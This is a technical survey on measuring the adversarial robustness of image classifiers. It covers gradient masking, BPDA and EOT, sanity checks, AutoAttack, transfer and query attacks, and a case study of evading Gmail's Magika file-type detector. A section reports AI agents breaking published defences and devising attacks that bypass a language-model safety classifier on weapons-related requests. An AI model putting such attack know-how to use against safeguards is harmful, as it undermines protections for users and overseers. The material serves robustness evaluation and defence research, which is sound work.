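One cause is a component with no useful derivative. Suppose that a defence rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Yet raising the value to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6, which may change the label. The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence exactly as it is to get its output, but computes the gradient as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged. For a classifier $f$ and a preprocessing step $g$ with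 $g(x)\approx x$, the approximation at an input $\hat{x}$ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

If $g$ changes its input a lot, the attacker can use another smooth function that approximates $g$. Each gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps, but it still makes progress. The approximation should replace $g$ only in the backward pass, where the gradient is calculated. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass as well made the attack useless against one defence and many times weaker against another.

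Randomness can also mask gradients. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed for one size may point in the wrong direction for the next. The attacker can instead average the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\frac{\nabla_x L(x,y;r_1)+\dots+\nabla_x L(x,y;r_n)}{n}.$$

Here $L(x,y;r_i)$ is the loss when the defence makes the random draw $r_i$. With independent draws, the random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network. Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the randomness at a single value to check whether it is what stops the attack, because if the attack still fails, something else is stopping it.

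Masking can also result from very long computations. Some defences run an optimisation loop on the input before classifying it, and the gradient through the loop is a product with one factor per pass. If every factor is 0.5, a hundred passes multiply the gradient by about $10^{-30}$. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged. They write the input as $x=h(z)$, where $h$ is a smooth function that produces only such inputs, and follow the gradient with respect to $z$. BPDA can also work here if the attacker approximates the whole loop.

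### Sanity checks

An evaluator can detect many failed attacks by comparing results whose order is known in advance. Each check below follows from what the attacker is allowed to do.

A model's true robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall as the perturbation budget grows, because every change allowed under a budget of 4/255 is also allowed under 8/255. If the measured accuracy rises, the attack at the larger budget missed adversarial examples that the attack at the smaller budget found.

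An attack with an unlimited budget must reduce accuracy to 0%, because the attacker can replace a cat with a dog. A weaker check applies at smaller budgets. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same plain grey, so the model must give them all one label. On CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of test images in ten classes, that label is right for only 10% of them, so the attack should reduce accuracy to 10% or lower. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial examples in voting, reports a failure of the first check, in which an iterative attack with an unlimited budget still left a classifier with 16% accuracy. The paper attributes this to gradient masking under the cross-entropy loss.

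An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a single-step attack, because it can begin with the same step and keep the most damaging input it finds. If single-step FGSM succeeds more often than iterative PGD, the PGD attack is probably stuck or contains an error.

**Gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones overall.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack on their own copy of the model, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong. Gradients also provide much more information per step than scores or labels alone. There should therefore be very few images on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) applied this check to two rival defences, CAAA and SODEF. It found that a black-box attack was stronger than white-box AutoAttack against each, and concluded that both mask gradients.

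The evaluator should also confirm that every altered image lies within the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version in which a bug allowed changes ten times too large. Such a mistake makes a defence look weaker than it is.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues say that an ineffective defence could pass every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences did not satisfy every item. In 2019, gradient-free attacks performed poorly against randomised models, so a comparison with them could miss masking caused by randomness.

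### Why white-box robustness covers black-box attackers

If no adversarial example exists within the budget around a given image, no attacker who respects that budget can succeed on that image, whatever they know about the model. Knowledge of the model only helps an attacker find adversarial examples that already exist. True white-box robustness therefore implies robustness to every black-box attacker with the same goal and budget.

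The implication does not hold for a measured score. Let $r$ be the true robust accuracy, $m$ the accuracy measured under a white-box attack, and $b$ the accuracy under some black-box attack, all on the same images with the same budget. Neither attack can find adversarial examples that don't exist, so

$$r\le m\quad\text{and}\quad r\le b.$$

These inequalities allow either $m$ or $b$ to be larger. If the white-box attack is weak, a black-box attacker may do better, as happened with thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it had an accuracy of 80% under its developers' white-box attack, but adversarial examples made on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%. As a guarantee of accuracy against less informed attackers, the 80% was therefore too high by at least 13 points.

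A model that is robust to black-box attacks may not be robust to white-box attacks, because a black-box attacker may fail to find adversarial examples that exist. Even a model that is truly robust to white-box attacks may be vulnerable to attackers with other capabilities, such as rotating the image.

### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All the papers claimed white-box robustness without mathematical proof. Seven defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, using the threat model in each original paper. The table gives the results for which both accuracies are available. The rows are not comparable because the datasets and budgets differ.

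| Defence | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the image before classification | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend with an ordinarily trained classifier | 46% | 9% |

The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack that averages over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT does this averaging. The developers of stochastic activation pruning had tested it with only one gradient step, and its accuracy fell to 0% under an iterative attack with averaging. Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to rebuild images of handwritten digits, was only partially broken and kept an accuracy of 55%.

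The two remaining defences were adversarial training with PGD, which had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and a related method, which had 15% at half that budget. Athalye and colleagues could not refute either paper's claims. Adversarial training did better alone than combined with thermometer encoding, where accuracy was only 30%. The combined model had trained against a weak attack, so it did not learn to resist the stronger one.

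Testing practices improved over the next two years. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defence papers that included adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke every one. For most of them, accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. The developers of all but one defence replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

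These results are harder to explain than those from 2018, because almost all the original papers had tried adaptive attacks and the new attacks needed no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues blame the way researchers used existing tools. Many developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own defence. Others added complications that made the search harder. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, and most were close to plain gradient descent with a better loss. Using a consistent loss was important in five of the thirteen cases, and attacking the full defence was important in seven.

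No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning. They claim that the original tests did not support the reported accuracies, but not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. Few researchers re-evaluate published defences. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing new defences, one re-evaluated old ones.

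### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein found that even developers who tried to follow published guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly, because they had to choose attack settings by hand for each new defence. Their solution was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance.

Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. They start with a step size of $2\epsilon$ and halve it when progress slows. They judge progress at set points by whether at least 75% of recent steps raised the loss and whether the highest loss so far has improved. After each halving, they restart from the input with the highest loss so far. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a form of DLR aimed at nine wrong labels in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that gives a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes up to 5,000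 queries per image.

In Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models, changing the loss used in PGD lowered average accuracy more than adjusting the step size automatically. The best standard version of PGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.84%. Adjusting the step size automatically reduced this to 54.00%, while keeping a fixed step size and switching to the DLR loss reduced it to 50.47%. Making both changes reduced it to 48.53%.

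Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as proof that the defence works.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to rank models. Its organisers partly disagree with Tramèr and colleagues, arguing that evaluators can mostly estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if the benchmark restricts which models it accepts. RobustBench excludes, for example, classifiers whose gradients are zero. The organisers accept that developers might adapt defences to AutoAttack itself, so they invite adaptive attacks from others and show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model.

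As of July 2026, Bunzel lists the following models as the most robust in each of the leaderboard's four categories. CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset | Perturbation budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 for each value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 for each value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
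| ImageNet | 4/255 for each value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is for half the budget used in the first and third rows, so it does not show that ImageNet is easier to defend than CIFAR-100. All four models use the method introduced in *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Under 50 steps of PGD, its CIFAR-10 model scores 78.21% and its CIFAR-100 model scores 50.64%. AutoAttack lowers these scores by about another 3 and 6 points, respectively. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these results are the best listed but may not be the best achieved.

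Zhang and colleagues' attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, supports Tramèr and colleagues' argument for custom attacks. The defence combines predictions from several layers and random versions of an image, and it had withstood several state-of-the-art attacks. Zhang and colleagues found that its randomness and the way it combined predictions caused severe gradient masking. Using standard adaptive techniques, they reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A fixed set of attacks works well for conventional networks with usable gradients, but for an unusual design the evaluator still has to work out why standard attacks might fail.

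### Attacks developed by AI agents

AI agents can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published image defences on their own. It has 51 implementations of real defences from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An agent gets the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

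The agent gets the defence to run, makes it differentiable, tries one gradient step and then builds an iterative attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did best on the real defences, got 31 of the 51 running and made 22 differentiable. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its iterative attack on 11. Many failures were ordinary programming problems, and none of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. Other failures came from gradient masking, which the agents failed to fix when a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction. The real defences averaged 63.5% accuracy under the agent's attacks, compared with 85.8% under the simplest baseline, which returns the images unchanged.

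Results improved quickly. In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, while a combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures understate what current agents can do. Breaking a defence in the benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because some implementations are simplified or use poor settings.

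Agents can also invent better attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly modified and tested white-box attacks on language models, starting from a library of more than 30 published methods. Their attacks outperformed all of these methods. *Claudini* reports that the best attack against one safety model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, had a success rate of up to 80% on requests related to weapons of mass destruction, while existing methods stayed below 50%. The agents do well because each attempt gets a clear score to improve. Agents can also read a defence's code and change the attack to suit it, so Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds in general, although it was right about fixed programs in 2020.

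### Baselines for a white-box result

The undefended model is the simplest baseline for a white-box test. Comparing its clean accuracy with the defended model's shows how much accuracy the defense sacrifices. The baseline also checks the attack, which should reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to nearly 0% at the usual perturbation budgets. If accuracy stays much higher, the defended model's result is weak evidence of robustness.

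A more demanding baseline is an adversarially trained model of the same size, with the same training data. Larger networks and extra data can increase robustness, so a new defence that uses either may beat older models even if its central idea adds nothing. Bunzel found that 26.5% of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget used additional data. Developers should train the same network with and without a new component to isolate its effect. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports such a comparison, in which adding the proposed component to an adversarially trained network raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.99 percentage points when each image was scored by its worst result.

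Both models being compared need to be trained and tested against a strong attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences, including thermometer encoding, reduced robustness when added to adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues found that PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

Where a mathematical proof is available, it provides a third baseline. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that the model gives the correct label under every permitted change. In the notation used above,

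$$\text{certified accuracy}\le r\le m.$$

If a model has a certified accuracy of 45% and an accuracy of 60% under attack, its true robust accuracy lies between the two. A second model with 40% accuracy under attack, on the same images and with the same perturbation budget, is certainly less robust. If the second model scored 55%, it would be unclear which model was more robust.

Certified bounds are often too low to settle a comparison. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 at large budgets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still finds no defence that combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large systems. It describes adversarial training as robust in tests, but computationally demanding for large models and unreliable against attackers outside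 the threat model used in training.

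## Evaluation when the attacker cannot query the model

Someone who e-mails malware often can't test the file on the recipient's scanner first. If they also lack the scanner's parameters, they can neither compute its gradients nor learn from failed attempts. They can still use a transfer attack, because adversarial examples made for one model sometimes fool another. The attack has three steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate, a model that does a similar task to the target. The attacker may download a public model or train one on their own data.
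2. Run a white-box attack such as PGD on the surrogate, within the perturbation budget.
3. Submit the result to the target once.

An evaluator usually has access to the target but must not use it in the first two steps. If they try ten surrogates against the target and report only the best, they give the attacker feedback that the threat model rules out.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) specifies an attacker who has labelled public data and can train a surrogate, but can't query the target or see its architecture or parameters. Every target receives the same altered network traffic, so differences in the attack's success between targets can't come from differences in the attacker's access.

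### An imperfect surrogate in the linear example

The linear classifier in the first section has 10,000 weights, each $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose that an attacker doesn't know them but has a surrogate whose weights have the same sign for 60% of the features. The attacker changes every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the surrogate's score. This lowers the target's score by $\epsilon$ for 6,000 features and raises it by $\epsilon$ for the other 4,000, so the score falls by

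$$6{,}000\,\epsilon-4{,}000\,\epsilon=2{,}000\,\epsilon.$$

If the surrogate agrees with the target on a share $p$ of the $n$ signs, the score falls by $n(2p-1)\epsilon$. At 60% agreement, the fall is a fifth of the white-box figure but 20 times the typical effect of random signs. An attacker with this level of agreement can flip the label of an input with a score of $600\,\epsilon$ by changing each feature by slightly more than $0.3\,\epsilon$. With the full budget of $\epsilon$ per feature, just over 53% agreement would be enough.

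The surrogate's score falls by $10{,}000\,\epsilon$ whatever the value of $p$, so the attacker can't use success on the surrogate to judge how well the surrogate matches the target.

An attacker can do better by combining surrogates. Suppose that three surrogates each agree with the target on 60% of the signs and make their mistakes independently. If the attacker follows the majority for each feature, the direction is right with probability $0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=64.8\%$, and the target's score falls by about $2{,}960\,\epsilon$. If all three make the same mistakes, combining them is no better than using one.

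In real networks, an attack can also exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested adversarial examples made on ResNet-50, an undefended ImageNet network, against seven other undefended networks at a budget of 16/255. Iterative FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images but the other networks on only 7.5% to 36.5%. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2%, but it beat the iterative version on all seven other networks. The rule that an iterative attack should do at least as well as a single step therefore doesn't hold for transfer. Attacks designed to transfer are meant to rely less on such quirks, for example by averaging gradients over nearby images or transforming the image before computing each gradient. One of them, GRA, fooled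 the seven networks on 46.3% to 84.6% of images.

### What to report

Since success depends so much on the surrogate, a paper should report the surrogate's architecture, where the attacker's data came from and how much that data overlaps with the target's training data. It should also say whether the attacker used public pretrained models, which can be enough even if the attacker trains nothing. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to attack ten commercial language models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6. They altered each image so that CLIP represented it much like a different image they had chosen. On average, the attack made the commercial models respond as if they had been given the chosen image 77.1% of the time.

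How the surrogate was trained also affects how well its adversarial examples transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain PGD examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other undefended networks 6.2% of the time at a budget of 16/255. With an adversarially trained Swin-B as the surrogate, the average was 78.5%. The two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training, but *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also finds, across many pairs of models, that examples from adversarially trained surrogates transfer better. The advantage may depend on a large budget. At 4/255, PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time.

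A paper must also state the budget and whether the attack is targeted. The table gives average success rates from Wang, Zheng and colleagues for OPS, the strongest of the transfer attacks they compared. The surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, and the targets were three other undefended networks.

| Goal | Budget 16/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 71.9% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong label | 11.7% | 0.3% |

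The attack succeeded on the surrogate at least 95% of the time in all four settings, so the low figures come from poor transfer, not from a failed search.

### When the attacker's data and model differ from the target's

Many experiments train the surrogate on the same dataset as the target, which real attackers can seldom do. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework for testing other cases. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, where balance means the share of training examples in each class.

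| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 (white-box) | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

Real attackers outside the white-box case don't know which row describes them, so a result for one row is weak evidence about the overall threat.

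Alecci and colleagues collected images through Bing and Google for three two-class tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They trained 72 models with three architectures and four class balances, then ran about 13,000 tests. Attacks did much better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, and mostly failed otherwise. Simple changes that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, beat the optimised attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, most often when the architectures differed.

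Class balance also affected attack success. When men made up only 20% of a target's training photographs, attacks on photographs of men worked regardless of the balance of the surrogate's data, but it was very hard to make the same target classify women as men. A success rate averaged over both classes would hide this difference, which matters for tasks such as malware detection, where one class is usually rare. But the experiments covered only two-class tasks and allowed changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times a budget of 8/255.

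How much a mismatch between surrogate and target weakens an attack depends on the task. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) tested five detectors of faked faces at a perturbation budget of 9/255. PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time in the white-box case and 89.8% when only the architecture differed, a drop of only about ten points. In the cross-dataset tests, it succeeded 65.1% of the time with the same architecture and 66.7% with a different one. However, all the surrogates and targets were trained on the same dataset, and only the attacked images came from another, so these rates do not show what happens when an attacker trains on different data.

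### How long to run the attack

Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of iterations, often 10 for untargeted attacks. Suya and colleagues argue that transfer attacks, like white-box attacks, should run for as long as more iterations help.

The experiments testing this idea used variants of iterative FGSM, with four ImageNet networks together as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Every target model classified all 100 test images correctly before the attack. In targeted attacks on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran for 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and it did better when each attack had 30 minutes per batch of five images. With more iterations, its success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 to nearly 80%, and this still took less time than 40 iterations of a third attack, Admix-FGSM.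 An attacker relying on the published comparisons would therefore have chosen the method that does worse under a time limit.

More iterations do not always help, and the attacker can't easily tell when to stop. The attacks fooled the surrogates on every image almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. The surrogates' loss was no better as a guide, because success against an adversarially trained target peaked at around ten iterations while the loss kept improving until the end of the run.

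Suya and colleagues recommend running each attack until its success on the target stops rising, and comparing attacks by running time. An attacker who can't query the target can't tell when success has stopped rising. A result from the best iteration therefore shows what a lucky attacker could achieve. To estimate what an attacker could expect, the evaluator should fix a stopping rule in advance, perhaps by setting aside one of the attacker's own models as a stand-in for the target.

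Easy tests can also hide differences between attacks. With a large budget, nearly all the untargeted attacks succeeded on undefended targets almost every time. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 points.

### A production malware detector

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, studied transfer in a system that protects real users. Gmail uses a neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and choose a suitable malware scanner. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. If an attacker makes Magika mistake a PDF for another type, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that can't recognise the threat.

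Google had released Magika publicly, and Gmail used the same parameters, so the first attack was white-box. Changing 13 bytes that don't affect how a file works made Magika misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats. In a test Google had approved, Gmail delivered an altered malicious PDF to an account the researchers controlled. They also had to remove the file's extension, because Gmail seemed to send files ending in ".pdf" straight to the PDF scanner.

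A further experiment tested whether keeping the model private would make it safer. The transfer attacker knows the architecture, the training code and the defence, and can collect similar files and train surrogate models, but does not know the private model's parameters, its exact training data or any secret key. When the attacker used one surrogate that differed from the target only in the randomness of its training, changing 10 bytes succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for the white-box attack. Attacking many such surrogates together brought the rate close to the white-box figure.

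Larger sets of surrogates also weakened other defences, including changing the private model's architecture, hiding which bytes it reads, and adjusting the public model so that its gradients differed from the private one's. Adversarial training failed once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered, and training against 15-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%.

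The fix that worked scrambles the bytes with a secret key before classification, using one round of the AES cipher (normal encryption uses at least ten). Changing one byte then alters several of the model's input bytes, in a way that depends on the key. Even an attacker with 512 surrogate models, each trained with a different key, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Google has deployed this defence in Gmail.

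Kerckhoffs' principle permits a small secret like this key, although replacing the key means retraining the model. The defence would not stop a white-box attacker who had the key. A malware author could also change 50 bytes fairly easily, since most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 harmless changes near the start of the file. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the number of bytes does not fully measure an attacker's effort.

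### Baselines for a transfer result

The simplest baseline for a transfer attack is random noise of the same size. Suya and colleagues found that a single random change caused errors on about 35% of images for Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network. If an untargeted transfer attack succeeded on 40% of the same images, its surrogate would have contributed little. Nasr and colleagues found that changing a large number of bytes at random could also fool a defended model, even the one with the secret key, so some of the successes against it may not come from transfer.

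A new attack should also beat a known attack that uses a simple ensemble of surrogates when both have the same data, pretrained models and running time. Wang, Ge and colleagues tested newer and established methods in the same way and found that some of the newer ones did not beat the established ones. When the evaluation tests a defence, the attacker should train at least some of the surrogates with that defence, as Nasr and colleagues did.

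Wang, Zheng and colleagues divide the transfer success rate by the success rate of the white-box attack on the same target, which serves as an upper reference. In one test with a perturbation budget of 4/255, they made PGD examples on an adversarially trained Swin-B and tried them on two other adversarially trained networks.

| Target | Transfer success | White-box success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
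| ViT-B | 13.6% | 42.0% | 0.32 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.2% | 14.2% | 0.15 |

The transfer rates differ by a factor of six, but only by a factor of two once each is divided by the white-box success rate. Much of ConvNeXt-B's apparent resistance to transfer therefore comes from its being harder to attack in general. This comparison is reliable only if the white-box attack is strong, and a transfer attack did better than the white-box attack against thermometer encoding.

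### Why resistance to transfer is weak evidence

A failed transfer attack doesn't show that the target is robust, because changes computed on the surrogate may be the wrong ones for the target. In the experiments by Wang, Ge and colleagues, an undefended vision transformer (ViT) correctly labelled 92.5% of the iterative FGSM examples made on ResNet-50. In the linear example, when only half of the target's weights have the same sign as the surrogate's, the transfer attack is no more effective than random noise, but an attacker who knows the target's weights needs only about a sixteenth of the budget.

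A better surrogate can reverse the result. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked eight defences that clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. They ran PGD through a surrogate cleaning step, averaging over its random choices, and succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at a budget of 4/255. The surrogate and the targets used the same classifier, so this result is for an attacker who knows the classifier but has no access to the particular cleaning method in use.

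Attack methods also improve while the surrogates stay the same. An earlier method, M-Attack, using the same three CLIP models as Nie and colleagues, succeeded on the ten commercial models only 36.2% of the time, less than half the rate of the newer attack. Anyone who had tested the commercial models with M-Attack alone would have greatly overestimated their robustness.

Even a sound result applies only to attackers who never gain more access to the model. An attacker who can later query it, for instance, can start from a transferred example and use the model's outputs to improve it.

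## Evaluation when the attacker can query the model but not see inside it

Many companies sell access to a model over the internet without releasing its parameters. A customer who wants to fool such a model can't compute its gradients, but can mount a query attack by submitting an altered input and using the model's answer to choose the next alteration. The attack's success depends heavily on what each answer contains and how many answers the attacker can collect, so an evaluator has to set both before starting.

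### Estimating the gradient from scores

Suppose the linear classifier from the first section returns its score for every query. The attacker queries the original input, raises one feature slightly and queries again. That feature's weight is $+1$ if the score rises and $-1$ if it falls. Learning every sign this way takes 10,001 queries, but an attacker seldom needs every sign. Each known sign lets them lower the score by $\epsilon$, so for an input with a score of $600\,\epsilon$, 601 signs, learned with 602 queries, are enough to change the label.

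It can be more efficient to change all the features at once. An attack called NES (natural evolution strategies) queries the model at $n$ random points around the current input $x_t$. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, write its estimate of the gradient as

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_t+\sigma u_i,y)\,u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is a random direction, $\sigma$ is a small distance and $L$ is the loss, which the attacker computes from the returned scores. Directions in which the loss is higher get more weight. Because the random directions average out to zero, the attacker can subtract $L(x_t,y)$ from each loss without changing the expected result, and this makes the estimate less noisy. NES then takes the same step as PGD, with $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

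Suppose each random direction in the linear example raises or lowers every feature by the same amount. After 1,000 directions, the estimate for each weight equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10{,}000/1{,}000}\approx 3.2$. Since the true value is only $+1$ or $-1$, the estimated sign is right 62% of the time. Moving all 10,000 features by $\epsilon$ against their estimated signs still lowers the score by about $2{,}480\,\epsilon$, more than twice as much as testing 1,000 features one at a time. The attacker has in effect used queries to build a surrogate slightly better than the 60% one in the previous section.

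A rough estimate of the gradient is often enough for real networks too. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in which attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time after recovering the signs of only the top 20–30% of gradient entries.

### Random search

An attacker with scores can also do without a gradient. Random search proposes a change, queries the model and keeps the change only if it helps. The best-known example is Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) introduced in a paper of the same name. Its loss is the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score, $L(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{k\neq y}f_k(x)$, and the attack succeeds when this gap falls below zero. If $x_{\text{new}}$ is the proposed image, the update is

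$$x_{i+1}=\begin{cases}x_{\text{new}} & \text{if } L(x_{\text{new}})<L(x_i),\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The attack begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full perturbation budget. At each later step, it picks a square at a random position and proposes moving each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit. With 10,000 queries available, the squares on a 224 by 224 image start at 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 on a fixed schedule.

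The square shape matters because many image networks apply small filters to patches of the image, and a square contains more whole patches than other shapes of the same area. On ResNet-50, attacks with squares took 73 queries on average, while attacks that changed the same number of scattered pixels took 339. Each pixel value could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13/255. Square Attack fooled the network on essentially every image the network had classified correctly, and half of these successes took 11 queries or fewer. Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, needed 727 queries on average and failed on 1.4% of images.

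Square Attack, which is part of AutoAttack, can also reveal gradient masking in a white-box evaluation. One adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits had 36.0% accuracy under PGD with 100 random starts, but only 2.4% under Square Attack. Accuracy was 94.9% under SignHunter, another score-based attack, so an evaluator who used SignHunter as the gradient-free check would have missed the problem.

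### Following the boundary with labels alone

With hard-label access, changing one feature of an input whose score is $600\,\epsilon$ reveals nothing, because the label stays the same whichever way the score moves. Labels are informative only close to the decision boundary. Hard-label attacks therefore usually start from a large change that already produces a wrong label, and then make it smaller. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe the loop that most of them follow. In HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, it has four steps:

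1. Find a point on the boundary between the original input and a misclassified one, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
2. Add small random changes $r_1,\dots,r_n$ to that point, one at a time. Record $z_i=1$ if the label is wrong and $z_i=-1$ if it is right.
3. Compute the direction $\delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i r_i$, which points roughly towards the region of wrong labels.
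4. Try a large step along $\delta$, halve it until the label is wrong, and return to step 1.

The attack succeeds when the misclassified point lies within the perturbation budget. Other attacks change parts of this loop. OPT measures the distance to the boundary along each random direction, which gives a better estimate of $\delta$ but takes several queries per direction. RayS considers only perturbations that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. It flips the sign of the change for a block of pixels and keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer.

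In the linear example, 1,000 labels collected at the boundary give the right sign for about 60% of the weights, compared with 62% from 1,000 scores. The difference is small because a linear model's boundary has the same orientation everywhere. A real network's boundary bends, so what the attacker learns far from the original input may not hold closer to it, and the attacker has to repeat the process many times.

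### How feedback changes the result

Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best targeted hard-label attack, which sees only the model's predicted label, at 20% with a limit of 10,000 queries. With the same limit, targeted attacks that could see the scores for all classes succeeded almost every time. Measured robustness to "black-box attacks" could therefore be 80% or close to zero, depending on whether the service returns only labels or full scores.

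The difference can be much smaller when any wrong label counts as success. Liu and colleagues compared hard-label attacks on ResNet-50, using 200 images and a budget of 0.05. The table gives the success rates at different query limits. ADBA is a faster attack related to RayS, and DPAttack is the method Liu and colleagues propose.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
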